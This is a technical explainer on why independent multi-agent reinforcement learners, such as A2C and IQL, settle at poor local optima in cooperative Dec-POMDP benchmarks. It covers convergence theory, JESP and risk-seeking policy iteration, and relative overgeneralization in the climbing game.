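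If IQL settles and its tables are accurate, each agent's preferred actions are a best response to the others, and the team is near a person-by-person optimum. But the teammates still explore, so each agent has adapted to partners that make random moves, and its policy may not suit them once they stop exploring. Amato points out that even with correct tables, if several joint policies are optimal, each agent may have two equally good actions and no way to tell from its own table which one its partner will choose. If $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ both gave a reward of 6, agents that broke such ties separately could choose different actions.

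Partial observability can cause trouble for Q-learning even when no teammate is learning. Peshkin and colleagues tested a simulated football game on a 6 by 5 grid, with two players against an opponent whose strategy was fixed. When a single Q-learner controlled both players and received only their latest local observations, it reached good policies in some runs and bad ones in others. Independent gradient learners did considerably better. An IQL agent that remembers its whole history avoids this problem, but its teammates' policies still change.

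Theorists have proved convergence for some decentralized forms of Q-learning. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) cites Arslan and Yüksel's result for weakly acyclic games, a class that includes team games, and adds that this line of work relies on strong structural assumptions. According to *Gradient play in stochastic games*, the result shows only that the learners approach the set of Nash equilibria in the limit. It gives no convergence rate and does not guarantee that the learners reach the best equilibrium.

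### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The strongest results for independent policy gradients concern Markov potential games. In a Markov game, all agents see the state, and each has its own reward. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines a potential game as one with a single function $\Phi$ that changes by the same amount as an agent's own value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. A game in which all agents share a reward is a Markov potential game, with $\Phi$ equal to their common value $V$.

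Leonardos and colleagues proved that if all agents run gradient ascent on their action probabilities at the same time, they reach an $\epsilon$-Nash policy, where no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. The number of steps this takes grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ with exact gradients and as $1/\epsilon^6$ with gradients estimated from sampled episodes.

In the proof, the agents' separate updates amount to one update on $\Phi$. Because $\Phi$ is smooth, these updates increase it until its gradient is small. With its teammates' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, in which a small gradient means that the policy is nearly optimal. This property, called gradient domination, rules out bad local optima when there is only one agent. When several agents learn, it guarantees only that each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its teammates' policies,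 so they reach an equilibrium where $\Phi$ may be far below its maximum.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* obtains a similar bound, in which the number of steps grows with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product. It also proves that learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium reach it in a finite number of steps. The equilibrium $(a,a)$ in the two-action game is strict, so learners that start close enough to it will finish there.

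The bounds are also far too loose to predict what happens in an hour of computing. The formula of Leonardos and colleagues for the number of steps is

$$\frac{16\,n\,\gamma\,D^2\,|S|\,A_{\max}\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions any agent has, $\Phi_{\max}$ the largest value of the potential, and $D$, which is at least 1, a measure of how poorly the starting distribution covers the states that policies visit. For two agents with two actions each, four states, $\gamma=0.99$, $\Phi_{\max}=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and the most favourable $D$, it gives about $2.5\times10^{14}$ steps.

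Real learners usually need far fewer, but *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) reports that the plain method can be very slow. It studies a variant that rescales each step according to how much the step changes the policy. The variant provably converges to an equilibrium too, and it was faster in two experiments. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) still describes finite-time guarantees for fully independent learners as considerably harder to prove than convergence.

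### Which assumptions fail in a Dec-POMDP

These theorems assume that every agent sees the state, whereas in a Dec-POMDP each agent has only its local history. The gradient derivation still holds, so A2C still performs gradient ascent on $V$, but a small gradient may no longer imply a best response. That implication also requires every state to have a positive probability of being visited under every joint policy.

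Treating local histories as the states does not repair the argument, because every episode begins with an empty history. The starting distribution gives longer histories zero probability, so $D$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. A local history also records the agent's own actions, so an agent that stops trying an action no longer reaches any history containing that action and learns nothing more about what to do there.

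A small game that Peshkin and colleagues borrow from Craig Boutilier shows the consequence, even though both agents see the state. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, where the team gets a reward of 5, and a risky one, where both agents choose $a$ or $b$ and the team gets 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. Suppose agent 1 always takes the safe branch, but on the risky one would play $a$ with probability 0.1, while agent 2 would play $a$ with probability 0.9. They would match 18% of the time and get −6.4 on average, so the gradient keeps agent 1 on the safe branch. The gradient for the choices on the risky branch is zero because the team never gets there. Learning has stopped, but agent 1 could raise the reward from 5 to 8 by entering the risky branch and playing $a$, so this stopping point is not even a person-by-person optimum. Peshkin and colleagues prove in general that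 some local optima of gradient learners are not Nash equilibria.

They also state the converse, that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient learners, but their proof has a gap. They infer that if no agent can gain alone, no joint adjustment can gain either. The function $-x^2-y^2+3xy$ is a counterexample, since starting from $x=y=0$ it falls when only one variable changes and rises when both change by the same amount. The proof in *Gradient play in stochastic games* does not rely on this step, but it covers only policies that store a probability for each action in each state.

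In the branching game experiment, Peshkin and colleagues used policies that give every action a nonzero probability. The agents typically drifted towards the safe branch at first. Rare visits to the risky branch then led agent 2 to commit to one action, and all ten runs ended close to the maximum of 10. If the experimenters had stopped the runs early, the long stretch near 5 would have looked like a local optimum.

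*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that agents can still reach an approximate Nash equilibrium under partial observability, without communicating, if the task meets certain conditions. Each agent's own part of the state must depend only on its own actions, so that the agents affect one another only through the reward. Old observations must lose their relevance at a steady rate, so that an agent can act on a window of recent steps, and training must visit the possible windows often enough. Under these conditions, the resources needed do not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Tiger does not meet the first condition, because either agent can reset the tiger's position for both by opening a door. Even in tasks that meet all the conditions, the agents are not guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium.

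### Alternating best responses

Planners that know the model can search for person-by-person optima directly. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced the standard method, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). JESP starts from some joint policy, computes one agent's best response while the others' policies stay fixed, and then moves on to the next agent. It stops when no agent can improve.

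Each best response is a single-agent planning problem whose hidden state combines the state of the environment with the teammates' observation histories. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes two ways to solve it. The planner can evaluate every policy the agent could follow, or it can use dynamic programming and consider only the beliefs the agent can reach from the initial distribution. Later versions keep the same loop, including one in *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) that replaces the explicit model with a simulator.

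With a finite horizon, the search must end because each policy change raises the team's value and there are finitely many deterministic joint policies. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to infinite horizons by giving each agent a controller with finitely many internal states. The researchers prove that this version stops at a Nash equilibrium after finitely many steps. The equilibrium may be only a local optimum, but they note that unlimited random restarts would eventually find the global one.

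Restarts work quickly in the two-action game. Only the starting policy of the agent that moves second matters, and if its probability of playing $a$ is drawn uniformly at random, a run ends at $(a,a)$ with probability $3/7$. Five runs all end there only 1.4% of the time. On a larger task, the best basin may contain only a tiny fraction of the starting points, in which case restarts help much less. The three seeds that Peralez and colleagues gave each learner are a weak form of restart, particularly if the untrained policies all begin close to even odds.

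JESP can escape some points where a gradient learner stops, because a best response sets an agent's whole policy, including what it would do after histories it currently never reaches. In the branching game, JESP would therefore send agent 1 down the risky branch at once. JESP cannot leave $(a,a)$ in the two-action game, although a risk-seeking version of the best response reaches $(b,b)$ even from the start at 0.9. Independent learners cannot simply copy the method because, as Amato notes, they would have to agree on whose turn it is to learn.

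## Did the learners reach local optima, or did they run out of training?

Cooperative tasks can have poor local optima, but A2C and IQL had not necessarily reached one when their hour of computing time ended. Their policies may still have been improving. Any neural networks they used may have been too small, or had too little memory, to represent a good policy. The training settings may also have been bad, such as a learning rate that was too high or exploration that faded too early. Each of these causes produces a low score, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

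### Tests that separate the causes

On the planning benchmarks, the experimenter can use the model of the task and a planner's nearly optimal joint policy for the following tests.

| Test | Result that points to a local optimum | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compute each agent's best response to its fixed teammates | No agent can gain | Some agent can gain |
| Start training at the planner's policy | The learners stay there | They drift away, or cannot copy the policy |
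| Train much longer | The score stays flat | The score keeps rising |
| Run many random seeds | Runs cluster at a few distinct scores | Runs spread over a wide range |

The best-response test measures how much agent $i$ could gain alone:

$$g_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi_i'}V(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V(\pi).$$

If $g_i$ is zero for every agent and the planner scores higher than the team, the team is at an inferior person-by-person optimum. If some $g_i$ is positive, the team is not at a person-by-person optimum, although a gradient learner may still have stopped at that point, as in the branching game of Peshkin and colleagues. For A2C, the experimenter should therefore also estimate the gradient from many episodes and check whether it is close to zero.

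An exact best response must track the teammate's possible observation histories. A 10-step episode has 1,023 of them in tiger, which is manageable, and about 2.4 million in boxpushing. At horizon 100, an exact calculation is infeasible without some way of merging histories. The experimenter can instead train a new single-agent learner against the frozen teammates. Any improvement this learner finds is real, but if it finds none, a better response may still exist. With IQL, the experimenter must also decide whether the frozen teammates keep making random moves, because that may change the best response.

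To start at the optimum, the experimenter trains each agent's network to imitate the planner's policy and then resumes ordinary learning. If the network cannot imitate the policy, it is too weak to represent it. If the agents learn the policy and keep it, the learning rule can maintain a good solution but has difficulty finding one. If they abandon it, noise, exploration or large steps are driving them away from it. The value estimates also need pretraining, because an untrained critic would give A2C wrong advantages and could ruin a good policy within a few updates.

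Training for longer is the simplest test, but also the easiest to misread. A learning curve can stay flat for a long time and then rise, as in the branching game, so a flat curve is weak evidence of a local optimum unless the run continues well past the point where the curve flattened. Experimenters should also measure training in episodes rather than hours, because fewer long episodes than short ones fit in an hour.

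Running more seeds shows how often a learner finds a good solution. If one starting point in five leads to the best outcome, three runs will all miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a reader could not tell from a single table entry whether the learner sometimes solves the task or never does.

### Which tests Peralez and colleagues ran

Peralez and colleagues ran only a small version of the last of these tests, with three seeds. Their experiments section includes no best-response check, no training from the planner's policy and no runs longer than an hour. It also omits the learning rates, network sizes and exploration schedules for A2C and IQL. Even the recycling runs that their appendix describes as settled may have been on a plateau after an hour. Their statement that the learners "get stuck in local optima" is therefore an interpretation of the scores. They published their source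 code, so other researchers could run the missing tests.

### A search without sampling noise

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan provide indirect evidence in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*. Their method, which uses no neural network, starts from a random joint policy and improves one agent at a time, calculating every value exactly from the model of the task. A low score therefore cannot be due to noisy gradients or too few episodes.

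Each agent's memory has only two states. At every time step, its policy maps its latest observation and memory state to an action and the next memory state. The policy can be random and can differ from one time step to the next.

1. Working back from the last time step, the algorithm computes the value of each combination of true state, observations, memory states and actions under the current joint policy.
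2. Working forward from the first step, it computes how likely each combination of state, observations and memory is.
3. For one agent at one time step, it averages the values over everything the agent cannot see, namely the true state and the teammate's observation, memory and action.
4. It finds the action and next memory state with the highest average for each observation and memory state, and changes the agent's rule accordingly.

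An update of this kind cannot lower the team's value, so the value converges. At that point, no agent can raise it by changing its rule at one time step while its other rules and its teammate's rules stay the same. This condition is weaker than person-by-person optimality, which requires that no agent can gain even by changing its whole policy at once.

The full method adds two ingredients. The first is a conservative update, in which the agent moves only part of the way towards the new rule:

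$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{greedy}}.$$

*Efficiently searching for good agent state based policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Mahajan, 2026) explains why this is necessary. After one round of full updates, every rule is deterministic, so some combinations of observation and memory never occur and the algorithm has no information for improving their rules. Mahajan also found the problem in single-agent tasks with one bit of memory, so it does not require a second agent. The talk applies a mixing weight of 0.05 to the old policy, but the formula above applies the weight to the new one, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

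The second ingredient is a risk-seeking objective. In place of the ordinary average of a random reward $X$, the algorithm uses

$$\mathcal R_\lambda(X)=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],\qquad \lambda>0 .$$

When $\lambda$ is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average, and as $\lambda$ grows, the best outcomes count for more. In the two-action game, an agent whose partner plays $a$ with probability 0.9 prefers $a$ on the ordinary average. With $\lambda=1$, $a$ is worth about 1.9 and $b$ about 3.7, so the agent switches to $b$ and its partner then follows. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.55, the 10% chance of a reward of 6 does not outweigh the 90% chance of a mismatch, and the team still ends at $(a,a)$.

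The algorithm starts with a positive $\lambda$, lowers it steadily to zero, and continues with the ordinary average until the policy stops changing. While $\lambda$ is positive, an update can lower the team's ordinary expected reward, which lets the search leave policies where plain improvement would stop. The method requires a model of the environment, as a planner does. Mahajan describes a version that learns from samples as ongoing work, and *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a related objective to decentralized actor-critic learners.

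With both ingredients, Sinha and colleagues came close to the best planners on three of four benchmarks. At horizon 100 they scored 308.79 on recycling, which is optimal. They scored 2352.18 on boxpushing, where the best known value is 2433.51, and 252.63 on mars, where the planner of Peralez and colleagues scored 255.18. On tiger they scored 120.30 against 170.91, and giving the agents more memory closes most of that gap. Their method's running time grows polynomially with the size of the task instance instead of exponentially, although they report that the established planners were faster on these benchmarks.

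### Removing the ingredients

Sinha and colleagues then repeated the runs without one or both of the ingredients. The table lists the scores from these runs alongside the A2C and IQL scores from Peralez and colleagues.

| Task and horizon | Neither | Conservative only | Risk-seeking only | Both | A2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recycling, 100 | 308.40 | 308.40 | 308.40 | 308.79 | 308.40 | 308.72 |
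| mars, 10 | 17.74 | 18.02 | 24.68 | 26.32 | 17.90 | 17.63 |
| mars, 20 | 35.72 | 35.80 | 49.37 | 50.47 | 34.43 | 35.27 |
| mars, 100 | 178.40 | 178.60 | 249.29 | 252.63 | 152.52 | 124.73 |
| boxpushing, 10 | 103.25 | 55.95 | 55.20 | 223.78 | 54.69 | 223.48 |
| boxpushing, 20 | 157.79 | 124.03 | 115.44 | 469.39 | 123.59 | 254.41 |
| boxpushing, 100 | 753.44 | 771.35 | 597.68 | 2352.18 | 599.97 | 560.16 |
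| tiger, 10 | −20.00 | 8.42 | −20.00 | 13.76 | −0.78 | −1.30 |
| tiger, 20 | −40.00 | 23.17 | −40.00 | 27.63 | −25.08 | −14.61 |
| tiger, 100 | −200.00 | 91.93 | −200.00 | 120.30 | −184.71 | −165.42 |

Mahajan's talk explicitly labels the conservative-only scores. The labels "risk-seeking only" and "neither" are less certain because they rest on the order in which Sinha and colleagues list the variants, but the mars scores support them. The conservative-only and "neither" variants both maximize the ordinary average and score within 0.3 points of each other at all three horizons, while the variant labelled risk-seeking scores about 40% more.

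Which ingredient helps depends on the task. On mars, risk-seeking alone recovers nearly the whole loss. Two of the four sites there give the highest reward when both rovers drill at the same moment, so a rover gains by assuming its partner will drill too. On tiger, risk-seeking alone achieves nothing, and conservative updates account for most of the improvement. Boxpushing needs both, since either one alone scores at most a third of what the full method scores at horizon 100. However, Sinha and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and the initial $\lambda$ for each task and then reused those settings for the reduced variants, which might have done better with settings of their own.

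### How the learners' scores compare

On recycling at horizon 100, A2C scores 308.40, exactly the same as all three reduced searches. This is unlikely to be chance, so A2C probably found the same policy as the searches or an equally good one. If so, longer training would not have recovered the missing 0.39 points unless a random fluctuation had moved the team to a different policy. IQL scored slightly higher.

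Mars is the most informative case. At horizon 10, A2C, IQL and the two searches without risk-seeking all score between 17.6 and 18.1, while the planner scores 26.31. At horizon 20, the same four methods score between 34.4 and 35.8. An exact search has nothing to estimate and no network to fit, yet it stops at about the same level as the learners. The learners' low scores at these horizons can therefore be explained without bad tuning or short training.

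At horizon 100, the plain search still earns about 1.8 points per step on mars, while A2C earns 1.5 and IQL 1.2. A2C finishes 102.66 points below the planner of Peralez and colleagues. The plain search finishes 76.78 points below the same planner, so about a quarter of A2C's gap is additional to the search's. For IQL, the additional loss is about two fifths of the gap. The learners plausibly headed for the same inferior kind of policy as the search but, in the longer episodes, ran out of training before they reached it. Runs several times longer would test this. If so, the learners' scores should rise towards the search's 178 and then stop.

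The agreement on boxpushing is less convincing than it looks. A2C scores 54.69 and 123.59 at horizons 10 and 20, very close to the conservative-only search's 55.95 and 124.03. But the search with neither ingredient scores 103.25 at horizon 10, and the conservative-only scores vary erratically with the horizon: 82.73 at 7, 53.00 at 8, 96.55 at 9 and 55.95 at 10. A team with eight steps could carry out the seven-step plan and lose very little on the last step, so these drops must reflect where the search happened to stop from its random starts. The match at horizon 10 therefore depends on that stopping point. By horizon 100, A2C is 171 points below the conservative-only search.

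IQL's results on boxpushing do not fit the pattern. At horizon 10 it scores 223.48, almost the same as the full risk-seeking method, and at horizon 20 it still scores twice as much as the conservative-only search. Whatever stops a best-response search on this task did not stop IQL in short episodes. IQL's score falls steeply at longer horizons, perhaps because it needed more training or because its random exploration finds the good plan only in short episodes.

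Even where the scores agree, the policies may differ, since two joint policies with the same value can send the agents to different places. The methods also search different sets of policies. Sinha and colleagues allow two memory states and keep the best of five starts, while Peralez and colleagues keep the best of three runs of learners that can, in principle, use their whole history. Comparing the policies directly, for example by recording how often each rover drills or how often both agents push the large box, would show whether they differ.

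### Tiger and the policy of always listening

A short calculation shows that always listening is not a person-by-person optimum on tiger, so it is not a local optimum in which the learners could have got stuck. A team that listens at every step scores −2 per step. The search with neither ingredient scores exactly that, and the learners scored a little more at horizon 100.

In the usual version of the task, the team earns 9 points if one agent opens the treasure door while the other listens, and loses 101 if the lone agent opens the tiger's door. Suppose agent 2 always listens. If agent 1 has heard the tiger twice on the left, it is about 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door is worth

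$$0.97\times 9-0.03\times 101\approx 5.7,$$

while listening again costs 2. Agent 1 can therefore improve the team's result alone. Working backwards from the last step, its best response to a partner that always listens is worth about −0.6 at horizon 10, instead of −20, and about 7 at horizon 100, instead of −200.

The search stops at −2 per step because it changes one rule at a time. An agent that acts only on its latest sound is 85% sure, and opening a door is then worth $0.85\times9-0.15\times101=-7.5$, which is worse than listening. To do better, the agent must store the first sound at one step and use it at the next, and neither change helps without the other. Conservative updates probably help because they keep part of the random starting policy, which leaves some information in memory for later rules to use.

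If A2C and IQL agents that remember their history were mostly listening at horizon 100, as scores of −184.71 and −165.42 suggest, at least one agent could probably have gained a great deal by changing its policy alone. In that case, insufficient training or exploration explains the result better than a person-by-person optimum does. At horizon 10, the learners scored −0.78 and −1.30, close to the −0.6 that a team can get when one agent opens doors and the other only listens. They may have found this arrangement in short episodes but not in long ones.

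The score alone cannot prove this, because tiger has even worse person-by-person optima. If both agents open the left-hand door at every step, the team loses 15 points per step on average, and neither agent can gain by switching to the other door or to listening. A best-response calculation on the learners' saved policies, which would be small at horizon 10, would show whether they had stopped at such a point.

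## Why does an independent learner avoid the action that the best joint plan needs?

An agent learns the value of an action from the results of trying it, and those results depend on its teammates. Early in training, the teammates act almost at random, so the agent estimates a low value for an action that works only when a teammate does its part. The agent may stop choosing that action before the teammate has learned to help.

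### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, a one-step game in which independent learners avoid the action that the best joint plan needs. Two agents each choose $a$, $b$ or $c$, and the team receives the reward in the table. The last column gives agent 1's average reward if agent 2 chooses each action equally often.

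| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ | Agent 2 plays $c$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays $a$** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent 1 plays $b$** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Agent 1 plays $c$** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best pair is $(a,a)$, but if agent 2 acts at random, $a$ has the lowest average payoff for agent 1, $(11-30+0)/3=-6.33$. If agent 1 acts at random, agent 2's averages for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore start by preferring $c$, and the team earns 5.

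The pair $(c,c)$ is not a person-by-person optimum, because agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to $b$ while agent 2 stays with $c$. Agent 2 can then switch to $b$ as well, which raises the reward to 7. At $(b,b)$, neither agent can raise the reward by switching alone, even though it is 4 points below the best reward. Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners followed this path and stayed at $(b,b)$.

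Even these small steps require the partner to explore very little. Suppose agent 2 mostly plays $c$ and tries $a$ and $b$ with probability $x$ each. Agent 1 then expects $6-35x$ from $b$ and $5-10x$ from $c$, so $b$ looks better only if $x$ is below 4%. Once agent 1 plays $b$, agent 2 prefers $b$ only if agent 1 tries each of its other two actions less than 2.7% of the time. Agents that keep exploring at a rate of 10%, spread evenly over the three actions, try each alternative 3.3% of the time. If their tables are accurate, they make the first switch but not the second. They stop with agent 1 playing $b$ and agent 2 playing $c$, which gives a reward of 6 and is not even an equilibrium.

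Reducing exploration over time removes this obstacle but creates another, because the agent then tries the better action less often. Claus and Boutilier point out that each shift can therefore take longer than the last.

The step from $(b,b)$ to $(a,a)$ is much harder. If agent 2 plays $a$ with probability $q$ and $b$ otherwise, agent 1 expects $41q-30$ from $a$ and $7-37q$ from $b$. Action $a$ beats $b$ only if $q$ is above $37/78$, about 47%, but $c$ is still the best choice until $q$ passes 73%, because its reward is 0 against both $a$ and $b$. If agent 2 plays $c$ instead of $b$ the rest of the time, agent 1 should choose $a$ once $q$ passes 31%. An agent that has settled on $b$ and explores only occasionally plays $a$ with a probability far below all of these thresholds.

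Seeing the partner's actions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe what the partner did and store a value for every pair of actions. Such an agent can learn that $(a,a)$ gives a reward of 11. But it weights the pairs by how often its partner has played each action, so its preferences end up much like an independent learner's. Claus and Boutilier argue, with an informal proof for one-step games, that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if exploration and learning rates decrease suitably, but they don't establish which equilibrium.

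Later experiments measured how often plain Q-learning finds $(a,a)$. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) reported that it did so in 16% of 500 trials, after tuning the exploration schedule by trial and error. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) reported that it did so in 1,661 of 10,000 runs, also after tuning.

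Wei and Luke's tuned exploration rate for this game was zero, and if the tables also started at zero, a simple count gives almost the same figure. Three of the nine pairs pay 0 and leave the tables unchanged. Of the other six, a pair with a positive reward makes the agents repeat it from then on, and a pair that pays −30 makes one of them avoid $a$ permanently. The team therefore reaches $(a,a)$ only if it is the first of the six to come up, which happens in one run in six, or 16.7%. On this reading, plain Q-learning did best when the first few plays decided the outcome.

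### Relative overgeneralization

The climbing game is an example of relative overgeneralization, in which an agent prefers an action that does tolerably well with many teammate actions to one that is best only with the right teammate action. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* traces the term to Wiegand, who studied algorithms that evolve separate populations of partial solutions. These algorithms scored each individual by its average result with all members of the other population, so the winners were "jacks-of-all-trades" that did reasonably well with an average partner.

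Independent learners can avoid the best joint action even when there are no penalties. In an example from Wei and Luke, the pair $(a,a)$ gives a reward of 10, and $a$ with any other action gives 0. The pair $(b,b)$ gives 5, $(b,c)$ and $(c,b)$ give 6, and $(c,c)$ gives 7. With a partner that acts at random, $a$ averages 3.33, $b$ 3.67 and $c$ 4.33, so both agents drift towards $(c,c)$.

Wei and Luke add that the problem arises only when each agent has at least three actions. Suppose a two-action game pays $M$ for $(a,a)$, a smaller $N$ for $(b,b)$, $x$ for $(a,b)$ and $y$ for $(b,a)$, and both agents start by choosing uniformly at random. Agent 1's averages favour $b$ only if $M+x<N+y$, and agent 2's only if $M+y<N+x$. Adding the two conditions gives $M<N$, which contradicts the assumption that $N$ is smaller, so at most one agent can initially favour $b$. That agent can still lead the other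 to choose $b$ too.

The many-robot recycling task can have the same problem, if its rewards match those in the earlier paper by Peralez and colleagues. With three robots, the team gets 15 for lifting a big can together and loses 10 if only some robots try. Two partners that choose at random among three actions both try to lift one time in nine, so the team averages −7.2 when the third robot tries. If the third robot does not try, the team is penalized only when a partner does, so its average is at worst −5.6. With seven robots, six random partners all try together once in 729 steps on average. This calculation ignores the batteries, but it is consistent with the learners' drop to about half the planner's score when a third robot joins.

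### Four other problems, and a stricter version of the first

Matignon and colleagues list five problems that keep independent learners from coordinating. Their "shadowed equilibrium" comes closest to relative overgeneralization, but its definition uses worst cases instead of averages. A joint policy shadows an equilibrium if some change by one agent at the equilibrium gives a lower reward than every change by one agent at that policy. In the climbing game, a lone change from $(a,a)$ or $(b,b)$ can give the team a reward of $-30$, while a lone change from $(c,c)$ never gives less than 0, so $(c,c)$ shadows both equilibria.

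Wei and Luke describe relative overgeneralization as a special case of this kind of shadowing, but their own example does not fit the survey's definition. If one agent changes its action alone, the lowest possible reward is 0 from both $(a,a)$ and $(c,c)$, so neither joint action shadows the other. The average rewards still mislead the agents.

The penalty game, another of Claus and Boutilier's games, has two equally good equilibria, $(a,a)$ and $(c,c)$, which both give a reward of 10. The pair $(b,b)$ gives 2, the mismatches $(a,c)$ and $(c,a)$ give $k$, which is zero or negative, and all other pairs give 0. If $k=0$, either $a$ or $c$ usually gets slightly ahead by chance and the partner adapts. With a large penalty, relative overgeneralization also occurs. Against a random partner, $a$ and $c$ each average $(10+k)/3$ and $b$ averages $2/3$, so $b$ looks better once $k$ is below −8.

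An independent learner can abandon the action that the best joint plan needs because its teammates explore. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that at least one of them explores at a given step is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 19% with two agents and 41% with five. A single exploratory action can have a lasting effect. Suppose two agents have found $(a,a)$ in the climbing game and agent 2 then tries $b$ once. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1's estimated value for $a$ falls from 11 to 6.9. With a learning rate of 0.9, which Matignon and colleagues used for plain Q-learning in this game, it falls to −25.9. Wei and Luke plot a run of their own algorithm on a version of the game with noisy rewards. Both agents preferred $a$ after about 2,000 rounds but had switched to $c$ by about 2,500.

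When rewards are noisy, an independent learner cannot tell whether a high reward came from luck or from its partner's good choice. In one of the survey's tasks, a safe option gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7, while the best option gives a fixed reward above 7. An agent that remembers only its best result will value the safe option at 14 rather than at its average of 7.

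An action's expected reward can change as the other agent learns, a problem called non-stationarity. In the climbing game, if agent 2 settles on $a$ after agent 1 has stopped trying it, agent 1 will not find out that $a$ now gives a reward of 11.

### How the Q-learning variants fared

Matignon and colleagues compared plain independent Q-learning with four variants. Distributed Q-learning ignores bad outcomes, and hysteretic Q-learning learns more slowly from them. WoLF-PHC adjusts an explicit policy and does so faster when the agent is doing worse than its own average. Recursive FMQ, which works only in one-step games, takes account of how often an action has brought its best reward. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended at the optimum. The "branching game" is a version of Boutilier's game with a safe branch and a risky one.

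| Task | Plain Q | Distributed | Hysteretic | WoLF-PHC | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, $k=0$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty game, $k=-100$ | 97 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Climbing game | 16 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Climbing game, partly noisy | – | 7 | 82 | – | 100 |
| Climbing game, fully noisy | – | – | 0 | – | 58 |
| Branching game, penalty 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
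| Branching game, penalty −100 | 6 | 100 | 100 | 8 | – |
| Branching game, penalty −100, noisy | 12 | 0 | 39 | 14 | – |
| Five-agent penalty game | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 97 |
| Five-agent penalty game, noisy | 10 | 0 | 56 | 1 | 94 |

Plain Q-learning handles games with several equally good equilibria but mostly fails in the climbing and branching games, where agents choose between a safe option and a risky one. With noisy rewards, its success rate fell from 98% of trials with three agents to 6% with four, and it also failed in the five-agent game. Distributed Q-learning solved every noise-free game but almost no noisy ones.

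The 97% success rate on the penalty game depends on a finely tuned exploration schedule, though it seems to contradict relative overgeneralization because $a$ averages −30 there against a random partner. Matignon and colleagues started with nearly random choices and multiplied the temperature, which sets the randomness, by a constant after every round. The success rate was 0% with a constant of 0.9, 62% with 0.99, 97% with 0.997 and 73% with 0.998. The high learning rate of 0.9 probably helped too, because the latest reward makes up nine-tenths of each updated entry, which therefore hardly averages over the partner's actions.

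Plain Q-learners were cautious in larger tasks. Two predators had to corner a prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and the team lost 50 points if one moved in without support or both landed on the same cell. Plain Q-learning incurred the fewest penalties in the last 1,000 test runs, 2,325 against 6,109 for distributed Q-learning, but it also made the fewest captures. Size alone was less of an obstacle. After 300 trials on a simulated surface of 270 actuators that together moved an object, plain Q-learning needed about 20 steps to reach the goal. The best policy without noise takes three steps. At most 16 actuators affected the object at once.

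### When several steps must succeed before the reward arrives

In a longer task, an agent also learns from the values of the states its actions lead to, so misleading averages in later states can distort the values of earlier actions. Wei and Luke built three multi-step games to test this. In the first, only the values of later states mislead, and tuned Q-learning found an optimal policy in 3,350 of 10,000 runs. In the second, the immediate rewards mislead as well, and tuned Q-learning succeeded in only 514 runs. Distributed Q-learning solved the first game in every run and the second in 9,258, so both games were learnable.

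Boxpushing has this structure, because an agent can push a small box alone but needs its partner for the large one. In a simplified version with invented numbers, moving a small box earns a reward of 10 and moving the large box earns 100. Each agent has four actions, and moving either box takes three correct actions in a row from each agent involved, ending with a push. An agent acting at random moves a given small box on average once in 64 attempts, while two agents acting at random move the large box once in 4,096.

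An agent about to push the large box earns 100 only if its partner is pushing too. Pushing beats taking a small box only if the partner is there more than 10% of the time. A random partner makes the three right moves 1.6% of the time, so both agents learn to prefer small boxes. Once they have settled on small boxes and explore at a rate of 10%, a partner reaches the large box by accident only if it makes three particular random moves in a row, which happens about once in 64,000 attempts. Learning to take small boxes is useful, but it makes the agents a thousand times less likely to discover the better plan.

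An agent also learns little from its first rare successes. In Q-learning without stored experience, the first joint push raises the Q-value of the push itself. The Q-value of the move before it rises only after a second success, and that of the first move, where the agent chooses between the boxes, only after a third. Every failed attempt in between lowers the same Q-values.

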